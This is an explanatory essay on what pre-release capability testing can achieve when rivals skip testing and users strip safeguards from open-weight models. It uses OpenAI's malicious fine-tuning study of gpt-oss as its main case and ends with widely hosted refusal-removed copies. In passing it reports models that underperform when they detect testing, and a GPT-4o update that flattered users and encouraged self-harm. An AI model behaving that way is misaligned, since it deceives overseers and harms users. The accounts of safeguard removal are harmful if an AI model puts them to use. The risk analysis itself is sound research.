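# What pre-release testing of AI models can do about developers who do not test and users who make models more dangerous

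## What a capability test before release can promise

A capability test measures what an AI model can do in a dangerous field, such as hacking or biology, before its public release. Developers consider the result when deciding whether to release the model, to whom, and with what protections. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, found that twelve companies published or updated written plans for managing such risks in 2025. Most of this work was voluntary at the time.

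A test examines one model from one developer, but someone planning an attack can choose among many models and alter some of them. The protection a test gives therefore depends largely on what happens outside the company that ran it.

### How a test works

Testers first choose a field, work out how a person might use a model's help to cause harm, and write tasks that stand in for the hard steps. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes three main methods: automated tests; red-teaming, in which experts play the attacker and probe the model by hand; and uplift trials, which compare people who use the model with people who don't.

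The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well AI models can hack. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, covers 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. A person with a technical background and little security experience could typically solve the 18 easiest, while the eight hardest require at least ten years of security experience. Each model gets five attempts at a task and up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. The score is the average success rate. AISI also tests models in simulated company networks. One of these, called The Last Ones, involves a sequence of 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. These networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so a good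 score there does not show that a model could successfully attack a well-guarded company.

A test's result depends on choices such as how many attempts the model gets, its token limit and the tools it can use. Elicitation is the testers' effort to bring out the most a model can do, through prompts, tools or further training. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example of too little elicitation. On one benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of memory flaws called buffer overflows. Other researchers then gave the same model better software for working through the problem, without retraining it, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. GPT-4 Turbo is now an old model, but its age doesn't affect the point.

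A threshold is a level of capability at which the developer has said it will add protections or hold back a release. The developer usually states this as an if-then promise. If a model could meaningfully help a novice make and use a biological weapon, for example, the developer will tighten security, restrict access and monitor use. Test results often don't show clearly whether a model has reached a threshold. According to Zhang, Anthropic conceded in February 2026 that, after extensive testing, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately funded state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. The company added that clearly ruling out the next threshold might soon be difficult or impossible under the current approach.

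### Open and closed models

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training, and anyone with a copy of them has the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets people use the model only through a service it controls. Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model.

After a model has learned from a large body of text, it goes through post-training, which is all the training that follows. Post-training usually includes refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data or tasks. A hospital might fine-tune a model to write better medical notes, but someone else might do it to remove the refusals or make the model better at hacking.

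A safeguard is anything that limits misuse, and refusal training is one kind. The developer of a closed model can also filter inputs and outputs, watch for abuse, ban users and withdraw the model. It can do none of this with copies of the weights that people have downloaded, and it cannot recall those copies. Refusal training remains in the downloaded weights, but AISI notes that people who hold them can often reverse it easily. Releasing the weights also has real benefits, including private hosting of sensitive data, adaptation to languages that large companies neglect, and safety research that needs access to the weights.

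The difference changes what a test has to measure. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues for testing every model both with and without its safeguards. The two results give four possible cases.

| | Model with safeguards refuses reliably | Model with safeguards often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous capability found without safeguards** | Closed service and open weights both likely safe | Possibly safe for now; safeguards need work before a stronger model arrives |
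| **Dangerous capability found without safeguards** | Possibly safe as a restricted service; open weights unsafe | No release of any kind without stronger safeguards |

For an open-weight release, the row matters much more than the column. Bowen and colleagues warn that testers cannot always draw out everything a model can do, and this applies even to the top left cell.

### From "the model passed" to "the public is protected"

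Suppose a developer tests a model with care, and either releases it because it fell below the threshold or keeps it back because it did not. Four more things have to be true before the public is safer for it:

- The model in the test is the model that adversaries will use.
- The testers drew out at least as much as an adversary could.
- Every developer of comparable models tests.
- A bad result changes what the developer releases.

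When users modify a model, the model used in an attack is no longer the one that was tested. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, sorts possible attackers into four tiers, from ordinary users who run whatever they find to actors with money and computing power on a developer's scale. A professional team can strip a model's safeguards once and post the result for ordinary users to download, so few users need the skill to do it themselves. The obvious remedy is to test a modified model too. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which covers an open-weight model made with Swiss users in mind, describes testing each release candidate by hand alongside a version without its refusals, in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian, before a decision on release. Such tests cover the loss of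 refusals but not capabilities that users add.

An adversary needs money to make a model more capable, whether by fine-tuning it on specialist data, building better tools around it or paying for more attempts. Barnett and Thiergart argue that testing for misuse works only if the testers are better than the attackers at finding dangerous abilities. They expect testers to beat amateurs but doubt that testers can match a state. Testers of a closed model have an advantage because they can work on versions without refusals and fine-tune them as they like. This advantage is smaller if the company lets customers fine-tune the model through its service, because adversaries can readily get past the moderation there, as Bowen and colleagues warn. Once the weights are public, testers lose the advantage, and attackers, unlike testers, don't have to finish by a release date.

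Some developers therefore simulate an attack before release, as OpenAI did in 2025 with malicious fine-tuning of its gpt-oss models. Tse and colleagues want this for frontier open-weight releases in general, and they say it gives a tighter upper bound on what someone could extract from the weights. That seems too generous, because a simulated attack that fails shows what one team managed on one budget. It can raise the lower bound on the model's capability but cannot set an upper bound, and Barnett and Thiergart argue that no current method can. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at Mila in Quebec, similarly told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe" (quoted in Zhang). Tests may also understate what a model can do. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely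 to distinguish tests from real use, and that in experiments some have underperformed when tested.

Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge that a capable state may find it easier to do harm directly than to elicit it from a mediocre model, which offers testers some reassurance. They add that this no longer holds when models offer abilities the attacker lacks, or large savings. Running models is already inexpensive. AISI put the cost of a full run in its simulated networks at about $85 for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and at $46 and $1.19 for two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro respectively, though neither open-weight model completed The Last Ones.

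Careful testing at one company also does nothing about a rival that skips it. When Bowen and colleagues reviewed developers' published documents in early 2025, they found no safety evaluation for DeepSeek-V3 and only a cursory one for Alibaba's Qwen-2. Meta had described its weapons tests for Llama 3.1 in a single vague sentence. That evidence is old, and Z.ai's help in writing a risk framework suggests that habits are shifting. Governments can test in a developer's place, but AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, assessed GLM-5.2 only after Z.ai had published the weights, too late to affect the release. A voluntary White House scheme for reviewing frontier models for hacking risk covers certain closed models and reportedly not open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, from August 2026.

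Competition threatens the last link, between a bad result and a changed release. A company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to one that does not. Bengio and colleagues point out that there is no established way to validate, before release, a developer's own judgement that a risk is acceptable. Barnett and Thiergart expected pressure for quick and incomplete fixes, and expected companies to argue that the science is too young to justify stopping. Some companies have adopted written competitor clauses that let them lower their protections if a rival has released a comparable model with weaker ones. Still, test results sometimes change a release, even when they are inconclusive. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons.

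### The next-best model

An adversary who cannot get one model will use another. In a formula:

*C* = max (*T*ₘ + *E*ₘ), over every model *m* within reach

Here *C* is the adversary's capability, *T* is the capability that tests found in a model, and *E* is the enhancement the adversary can add to it. The models "within reach" depend on the adversary. An intelligence agency has more models to choose from than a teenager, and can add more to each. Because the formula takes a maximum, withholding one model lowers *C* no further than the level the adversary can reach with the next best model.

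In an invented example, a developer withholds a closed model that scored 80 in testing. An open-weight model that scored 60 is already available, and an adversary can raise its score to 75. Releasing the closed model would have given the adversary a model that scores 80, so withholding it lowers the adversary's best score by 5 points, less than the 20-point difference between the two test scores.

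Whether five points matter depends on how much capability an attack requires. If it requires 78, withholding the model prevents the attack. If it requires 70, the adversary could already have carried it out. The benefit of withholding is also temporary. If another developer publishes an open-weight model that scores 66, and the same 15 points of enhancement are available, the adversary reaches 81 whatever the first developer does.

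The example assumes that users of the closed service could not have raised the model's capability above 80. If the developer had instead been about to publish the weights, and users could have added the same 15 points, the adversary would have reached 95, and withholding the model would have kept the adversary's capability 20 points lower. Effective safeguards count as a negative *E*, which is why a dangerous model can sometimes be acceptable behind a service when publishing its weights would not be. The example is simplified, since capability does not sit on one scale, enhancement does not simply add, and an adversary who combines several models may do better than the best of them.

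Measurements in 2026 put the best open-weight models months behind the best closed ones. On AISI's short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and in the simulated networks it matched one from just under seven months earlier. AISI had found gaps of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) put a newer model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on a different hacking index. The gap looks shorter for general capability. The research group Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in the first part of 2026, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open-weight model 93 days behind on December 3.

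These figures compare *T* with *T* and leave out most of what a determined adversary would add. AISI says it made no special effort at elicitation and so probably underestimated the open models slightly. But CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models, even though it was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out. When the leading models are improving fast, a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability.

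The formula also helps distinguish marginal risk from absolute risk, which people in this debate often confuse. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to that from other models and tools already available. Absolute risk is the whole risk a model poses, whatever else is available. In the invented example, the marginal effect of releasing the closed model would have been five points, on top of an existing level of 75. Tse and colleagues use marginal risk to decide how much scrutiny a release deserves, with light measures for models well below the frontier and the heaviest for those that exceed it.

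When releases are judged by marginal risk, each can look acceptable because it adds only a little to what came before, while the total climbs to a level that nobody would have accepted in one step. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) called this the "boiling frog" scenario. For example, five releases that each raise the maximum by four points raise it by 20. The report's remedy is to fix a tolerable level of risk first and measure the additions against it. Tse and colleagues also acknowledge the problem and advise developers to review periodically whether the threshold for release should move. Marginal risk is a reasonable measure of whether one developer's restraint does any good but a poor measure of the overall danger, and it can't be calculated unless someone has tested the other models.

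### What tests are good for when they cannot block

Supporters of testing can fairly reply that it has purposes other than keeping models away from adversaries. A model that completes a task certainly has the ability, and people can act on that knowledge. AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities spread without the safeguards. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and international warnings followed. A developer can also use a test to time a release. In the invented example, withholding the model gained five points until a stronger open-weight model appeared, which may be worth a good deal if defenders use that time to prepare. Barnett and Thiergart, who do not want tests to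 be the main safeguard, grant that tests give governments concrete evidence and a shared reference point for decisions.

The reply also applies when other developers do not test. If open-weight models trail closed ones by some months, a test of today's best closed model gives a rough forecast of what an untested open-weight model will be able to do next year, whoever builds it.

The forecast is the less reliable part of what a test offers. AISI cautions that its measured gap does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps of April 2026. Barnett and Thiergart argue more generally that dangerous abilities can appear without milder ones appearing first, so a test may find nothing shortly before a dangerous ability arrives. Advance warning also helps only people who can act on it in time. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, used GLM-5.2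 to help defend itself during a breach, and that its head, Clem Delangue, thinks such defences could fend off millions of further attacks. In the same article, Papadatos calls that overstated because a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. If that is right, a warning of four to seven months mostly helps organisations that were already quick to patch.

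## OpenAI's gpt-oss: a developer imitates the adversary before release

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The larger has about 117 billion parameters and fits on a single data-centre chip. The smaller runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI cannot withdraw published weights the way it can withdraw a closed model. After it updated GPT-4o, a closed model, in April 2025, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts that episode with gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month when the paper was written.

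*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at OpenAI tried to find out, before release, how dangerous other people could make the larger gpt-oss model. Developers of earlier open-weight models, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, had estimated possible harm from how often the model refused unsafe requests. The team saw this as a flaw because refusal rates describe only the released version, not what other people could turn it into. They therefore used malicious fine-tuning, training gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it in two dangerous fields, biology and hacking, and then tested the result.

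### The adversary OpenAI assumed

Wallace and colleagues imagined an adversary with technical skill, the ability to collect specialist data, good software for reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for successful answers) and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. They assumed the adversary could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, since anyone who could would gain little from its release. The description fits a well-funded criminal group better than a leading AI company or a large state.

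The team trained the model with the in-house system that OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models. Few attackers could match that system, so the imitation was demanding in this respect, but it covered a narrow range of actors. METR (2025), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release and notes that OpenAI's scope left out actors with more money, including those who make a model more dangerous by accident. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and publishes the new weights. An attacker could then start from the start-up's model without paying for that training.

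The team measured danger against the High threshold in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's plan for managing severe risks. A model reaches High in biology if it can give novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get otherwise, in creating known biological threats. The framework also covers AI self-improvement, but Wallace and colleagues did no malicious fine-tuning in that area because gpt-oss was not close to High and they thought a little more training was unlikely to change that.

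### Results in biology

Further training easily removed almost all of the model's refusals of unsafe requests, and the model kept its scores on tests of general ability such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Other researchers had already done the same to many open-weight models. The OpenAI team described its methods only in outline and kept the altered models private.

For biology, the team also trained the model to use a web browser better and gave it specialist material, including exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, the skill where it trailed human experts most. They compared the result with three open-weight models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with a version of OpenAI's o3 without refusals. OpenAI had judged o3, a closed reasoning model, to be below High.

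The table gives the tuned model's results on the four tests that OpenAI ran itself. A "strong expert" here is one at the 80th percentile of the experts who took the test.

| Test | Against human experts | Against o3 | Against other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tacit Knowledge:** multiple-choice questions on know-how that people seldom write down | Above a strong expert (63%) | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
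| **Gryphon Free Response:** long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Above the expert score (about 20%) | Lower | Equal within the margin of error |
| **ProtocolQA:** finding the mistake in a published laboratory procedure | Below the median expert (42%) | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| **TroubleshootingBench:** the same kind of task, with procedures that are not online | Below a strong expert (36.4%) | Lower | Clearly higher |

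The model beat the experts on the two tests that mostly measure knowledge and scored below them on the two that require working out why an experiment failed. Its one-point lead over o3 on Tacit Knowledge means little, because o3 leads on that test as well in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The model card covers the final version of gpt-oss, while Wallace and colleagues used a near-final one.

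SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four further tests. On average, the tuned model did about as well as o3 on these tests, and it scored 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. SecureBio also tried longer design tasks and probed the model by hand. OpenAI reports that in this wider assessment the tuned model was still behind o3 in reliability and depth.

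Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding the browser. Refusals mattered most on Gryphon Free Response, where the released model scored zero because it declined to answer and the tuned model beat the expert score. Much of that gain probably came from knowledge the model already had. The other three tests ask harmless questions, which the released model seldom refused, so any gain on them had to come from the browser and the specialist training. Removing refusals costs an attacker far less than a seven-figure budget, and it may deliver a good part of what the more expensive attack would.

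The team also looked at whether filtering the model's early training data had made it safer. OpenAI had removed hazardous material from the text gpt-oss first learned from and cut several biology datasets by about half. If the cuts had worked, gpt-oss should have done worse in biology than o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without them. Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from both models and found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict.

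They conclude that the cuts had brought no easy gain in safety, and that an attacker might not gain much quickly by training the model on the missing biology text. Both conclusions are tentative because the comparison is between two different models rather than one model trained with and without the cuts. Casper and colleagues compare the result with other experiments in which filtering did sharply reduce biological knowledge. They suspect that the effect depends heavily on how a developer filters the data, so one mild attempt is weak evidence about whether filtering can be a lasting defence.

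### Results in hacking

For hacking, the team trained the model on 264 challenges from security competitions, in which contestants break into deliberately vulnerable software to find a hidden piece of text. They held back the professional-level challenges for testing. The tuned model did slightly better on these than the original, but the difference was within the error bars. The tuned model still scored below o3, by 3 percentage points according to OpenAI's model card.

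The team also tried the models on five small simulated networks, where an attacker has to chain several steps. Every model scored zero without hints. Wallace and colleagues write that hints produced some successes, but according to the model card, no model solved any scenario even with them.

Removing refusals and giving the model a browser had helped in biology, but neither helped with hacking. The original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tasks. The model did not try the browser in 74% of attempts, and it found information that advanced the task in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses in carrying out long tasks, such as running commands past their time limits, misusing tools, or giving up on promising approaches too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively for long tasks before release, and training on a few hundred hacking puzzles added little.

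Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which used gpt-oss-120b for comparison, reports several answers in which the model gave general advice about a hacking challenge instead of attempting it. A count of outright refusals could miss these answers. But they probably don't change the result, because Wallace and colleagues also tested a version trained not to refuse and found it not meaningfully better at hacking.

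Other methods of elicitation, such as having the model choose among several candidate next steps, added no more than four percentage points. That left persistence. An attacker can run the same model on the same target again and again, and the team estimated how far this would go with a formula:

pass@*k* = 100 × (1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*))

Here pass@*k* is the percentage of challenges solved at least once in *k* attempts, *p* is the chance of success on a single attempt, and *α* measures how independent the attempts are. If *α* is 1, they are fully independent. If it is smaller, the model tends to repeat its mistakes, and each further attempt helps less than the one before. In an invented example, a model with a 5% chance per attempt would reach a pass@*k* of 75% after about 27 attempts if *α* were 1, but would need about 730 if *α* were 0.5.

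Wallace and colleagues fitted this curve to gpt-oss's scores and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75% on the professional set. They call the estimate naive, and it extends the curve far beyond the measured scores. Whether needing that many attempts would stop an attacker depends on the target. A well-funded group searching open-source code for flaws on its own machines could tolerate hundreds of failures, but that many failed attempts against a live company network would probably give the attacker away.

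### The case for release

OpenAI's argument for publishing the weights had an absolute part and a marginal part.

In absolute terms, gpt-oss stayed below High even after malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, and the fine-tuned model scored at or below o3's level on nearly every test. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology or hacking.

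The assessment of marginal risk concerned biology, where gpt-oss was strongest. On most of the tests, at least one existing open-weight model matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of new capability in biology without significantly advancing what open-weight models could do. They wrote in the original abstract that their results had contributed to the decision to release. The abstract of the 2026 conference version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* omits that statement and concludes that the net new harm from the release "is limited".

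The marginal-risk argument grew stronger while the team was working. At first OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, which the tuned model generally beat in SecureBio's assessment. Then Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, and OpenAI found them competitive with the tuned gpt-oss. By definition, the marginal risk of gpt-oss fell when two other companies published their weights, even though the model itself had not changed. A few weeks earlier, the same model might have looked like a clearer step forward.

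### How well the case holds up

The comparison with other open-weight models was uneven because the team maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the others. To estimate what a browser could add, it tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial search product apparently built on DeepSeek R1. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore underestimated the other models' worst case. This error makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to those models than it was, so correcting it would strengthen the marginal argument.

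Other shortcomings in the testing could have led it to understate what gpt-oss itself could do. The training sets were small and uneven, with good coverage of cryptography puzzles but no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws. The team gave the model only basic tools, although other researchers had got better results by splitting work among several copies of a model or by supplying specialist software. The team also did not try further pre-training, such as training the model on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. The comparison with o4-mini suggests that further pre-training would bring no quick gain, but it does not test this directly.

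These gaps weaken the absolute argument, which requires gpt-oss to stay below a fixed threshold however hard an attacker tries. Some of them cancel out in the marginal argument, because an attacker could give Kimi K2 better data and tools too. OpenAI describes its hacking results as likely lower bounds on the model's capability, despite "worst-case" in the paper's title.

It is also unclear how far o3 was below the High threshold. METR describes o3 as close to High and reports that it scored above the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. o3 also fell short of strong experts on the new TroubleshootingBench. The conclusion that a model at o3's level was below High in biology therefore depended heavily on these two tests, both of which involve finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. One outside reviewer had suggested dropping ProtocolQA because it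 covers real laboratory problems imperfectly, but OpenAI kept it, arguing that dropping it would leave a major gap. In July 2025, weeks before the release, OpenAI had begun treating another of its models, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for what counts as High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them, explain why it chose them, or say how it had registered them. Outsiders can check the claim that the tuned gpt-oss was generally weaker than o3, but without the thresholds they cannot check the further claim that this placed it below High.

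OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review an early draft and details of the training data. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as most urgent. In response to the review, for example, OpenAI fixed an earlier version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated the models' performance, and ran all the models again. METR reports that OpenAI adopted nine of the 17 recommendations METR made, but METR's table adds up to eight.

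The reviewers' role was limited, however. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI had to approve METR's account of the review, and at the company's request METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper, though it did not change its conclusions. The European think tank CFG complains more broadly that decisions to release open weights rest solely on the developer's judgement, with no shared standards. OpenAI published far more than most developers had, and its decision may well have been right, but the company itself set the risk threshold, tested how close the model came to it and decided that the model was far enough below it to release.

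Better measurement would not remove the "boiling frog" problem that Wallace and colleagues warn of, in which a series of open-weight releases could reach High or beyond "even without any clear step change improvements".

OpenAI cleared gpt-oss partly by comparing it with earlier models, and gpt-oss then became part of the standard for a later one. Meta assessed Code World Model, its open-weight coding model, by comparing it with three models already available, including gpt-oss-120b. In the hacking competition tasks of a public benchmark, Code World Model solved 10 out of 40 and gpt-oss-120b solved 11. Meta concluded that publishing the weights would add no further risk of catastrophe. The new model was generally no better than the other three, so it did not raise the best capability available to an adversary.

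### Test scores and laboratory work

Most of the biology tests were harmless stand-ins that had a model answer questions about laboratory work, while the High threshold concerns what a novice could do with the model's help. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring that in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, they brought 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, into a working laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 sessions of four hours each.

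The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus common in gene therapy as a stand-in. The researchers told participants the goal of each task but not how to reach it, and participants had to choose their own materials from a long inventory.

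The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Models of the same generation had scored above experts on written tests. The models available to participants included o3, the model OpenAI compared gpt-oss against.

This is partly due to the models and partly to the people using them. The models often gave wrong answers when participants needed exact genetic sequences and the right materials, and novices may not know enough to recognise such errors. Some laboratory skills are also easier to learn by watching somebody do them, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

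The AI group did get further with the work. At growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model after the fact and estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, or from somewhat less likely to more than twice as likely.

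The trial is mildly reassuring about gpt-oss. It suggests that written answers alone from a model near o3's level would not enable many novices to complete a long laboratory procedure. The trial was too small to show more than that. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

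The trial was also easier in some ways than a real attack by someone starting alone, and harder in others. The researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and simplified some of the tasks. But the participants had four hours of general training in how to use AI, and they used ordinary models that nobody had tuned for the purpose. Hong and colleagues cite Wallace and colleagues when they warn that their own results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. Models have also improved a great deal since the summer of 2025, so the trial is weak evidence about novices working with the models of late 2026.

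### Later releases

In March 2026 Casper and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, gpt-oss was still the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported malicious fine-tuning tests before release.

Meta's report on Code World Model, dated May 2026, did not include tests with malicious fine-tuning. Meta assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert at developing language models. This assumption is weak for an open-weight model, because ordinary users can download a version that an expert has fine-tuned. Meta accepts that a fuller assessment of hacking ability would include such tests, and said it intended to explore them in future.

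Thinking Machines, an American AI company, came closer with Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters that it released on 15 July 2026. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) mentions tests of "refusal-suppressed variants", versions that the company had altered to estimate what the model could do without its safeguards. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains that Thinking Machines fine-tuned Inkling and a smaller related model to comply with harmful requests, then ran its tests for hacking and for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company reports that the altered models offered no new help in these fields and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release, one of them for weapons and hacking.

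Thinking Machines calls this a study "to elicit worst-case capabilities", but it matches only half of what Wallace and colleagues did. The company describes training the models to stop refusing, but not training them to be better at biology or hacking. It also gives no scores for the altered versions, so outsiders can't see how close the comparison was.

For hacking, the 2025 study offers weak grounds for the omission. The extra training added almost nothing to gpt-oss, but that result reflected a model that struggled with long tasks of any kind. Open-weight models such as GLM-5.3 have since become much better at hacking, and a few hundred specialist exercises might do more for a model that already manages its time and tools well. The only way to find out is to train one and test it, which may cost seven figures.

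## Copies of open models with their safeguards removed

OpenAI's researchers removed the refusals from gpt-oss for their own study and kept the altered models private. Others who alter open-weight models this way often publish the results. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article in the AI news publication Transformer, reported that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. Many were still there in November.

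The number of these copies has grown quickly. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, from May 2026, reported over 6,000 models under one such tag, up from about 600 in 2024. The tag refers to a technique that only recently became popular, so some of that growth may come from people switching methods.

These upload counts don't show how many people use the models. In a May 2026 alert, the law firm Akerman reported a claim by the creator of one removal tool that people had used it to make over 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. The creator has an interest in reporting a large number, and one person can download a model many times. Still, the total is not trivial compared with the three million monthly downloads of gpt-oss-120b, one of the most popular open-weight models.

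Removing safeguards used to take time and expertise. Akerman describes how a Financial Times journalist removed them from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes on ordinary hardware. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) altered all 21 open-weight models they tested so that the models complied with far more harmful requests and kept most of their ability.

### What Hugging Face takes down

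Hugging Face's content policy, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, restricts content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code. The company can moderate other models case by case if it sees an emerging risk, but ConductAtlas notes that the policy gives no criteria for doing so.

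The word "designed" is open to interpretation. A general-purpose model without refusals will write malicious code on request, but it will also summarise a contract, so the person who altered it can plausibly deny having designed it for attacks.

In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a copy of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 that had its safeguards removed and that its uploader had advertised for offensive hacking. Other stripped models from the same uploader stayed up, and so did models that other people had marketed for attacks. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one and not the others. A rule based on advertised purpose would be easy to evade, because an uploader can reword a description without changing the weights.

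A takedown also does not remove copies that people have already downloaded. In 2025 the image-model site Civitai banned models that imitate real people. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, users organised to save the models and re-uploaded them to Hugging Face. Downloaded language models are just as easy to re-upload.

Keeping the copies public has some value because it makes them easier to track. Tse and colleagues list monitoring publicly hosted variants among the few ways to learn what happens to a model after its release. A complete ban on them would probably push some of the traffic to places where nobody counts it.

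### How one person's work reaches everyone

The four tiers of user in Tse and colleagues' framework differ in what they can do to a model:

- Ordinary users do not change the weights. They rely on ready-made software and on published prompts that get around refusals.
- Skilled developers can fine-tune or edit a model with public tools and a single server.
- Professional teams can retrain a whole model and build software around it that lets it carry out long tasks.
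- Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to a developer's own.

Once someone has posted a model with its safeguards removed, an ordinary user can download it as easily as the original. The problem therefore extends beyond the upper three tiers, where it would mainly occur if each tier had to remove the safeguards itself. Tse and colleagues conclude that the capability thresholds for open-weight models may need to be lower than those for closed ones.

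Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that offering the modified models to everyone without restriction is different. If he is right, public hosting adds little to what a capable criminal group can do, and mainly helps people who would otherwise have given up when the model refused.

Hardware limits this somewhat, because the largest open-weight models need far more computing power than a home computer has. Tse and colleagues therefore expect the risk at the frontier to be concentrated among actors with resources. Hosted services weaken that limit. *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (Mills, 2026) describes a company that began selling subscriptions to open-weight models with their safeguards removed in September 2026. A subscriber needs neither the skill to alter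 a model nor the machines to run it. According to 商傳媒 (2026), a Taiwanese news outlet, the company built its newest model on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had released only the month before.

A hosted service at least has an operator who can refuse requests and ban customers. This one reportedly still blocks text about child sexual abuse and self-harm, so its stripped models keep some limits, which the seller chose. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, objected that US companies were selling dangerous capabilities without oversight. No federal policy requires developers to build particular safeguards into their models, as 商傳媒 notes.

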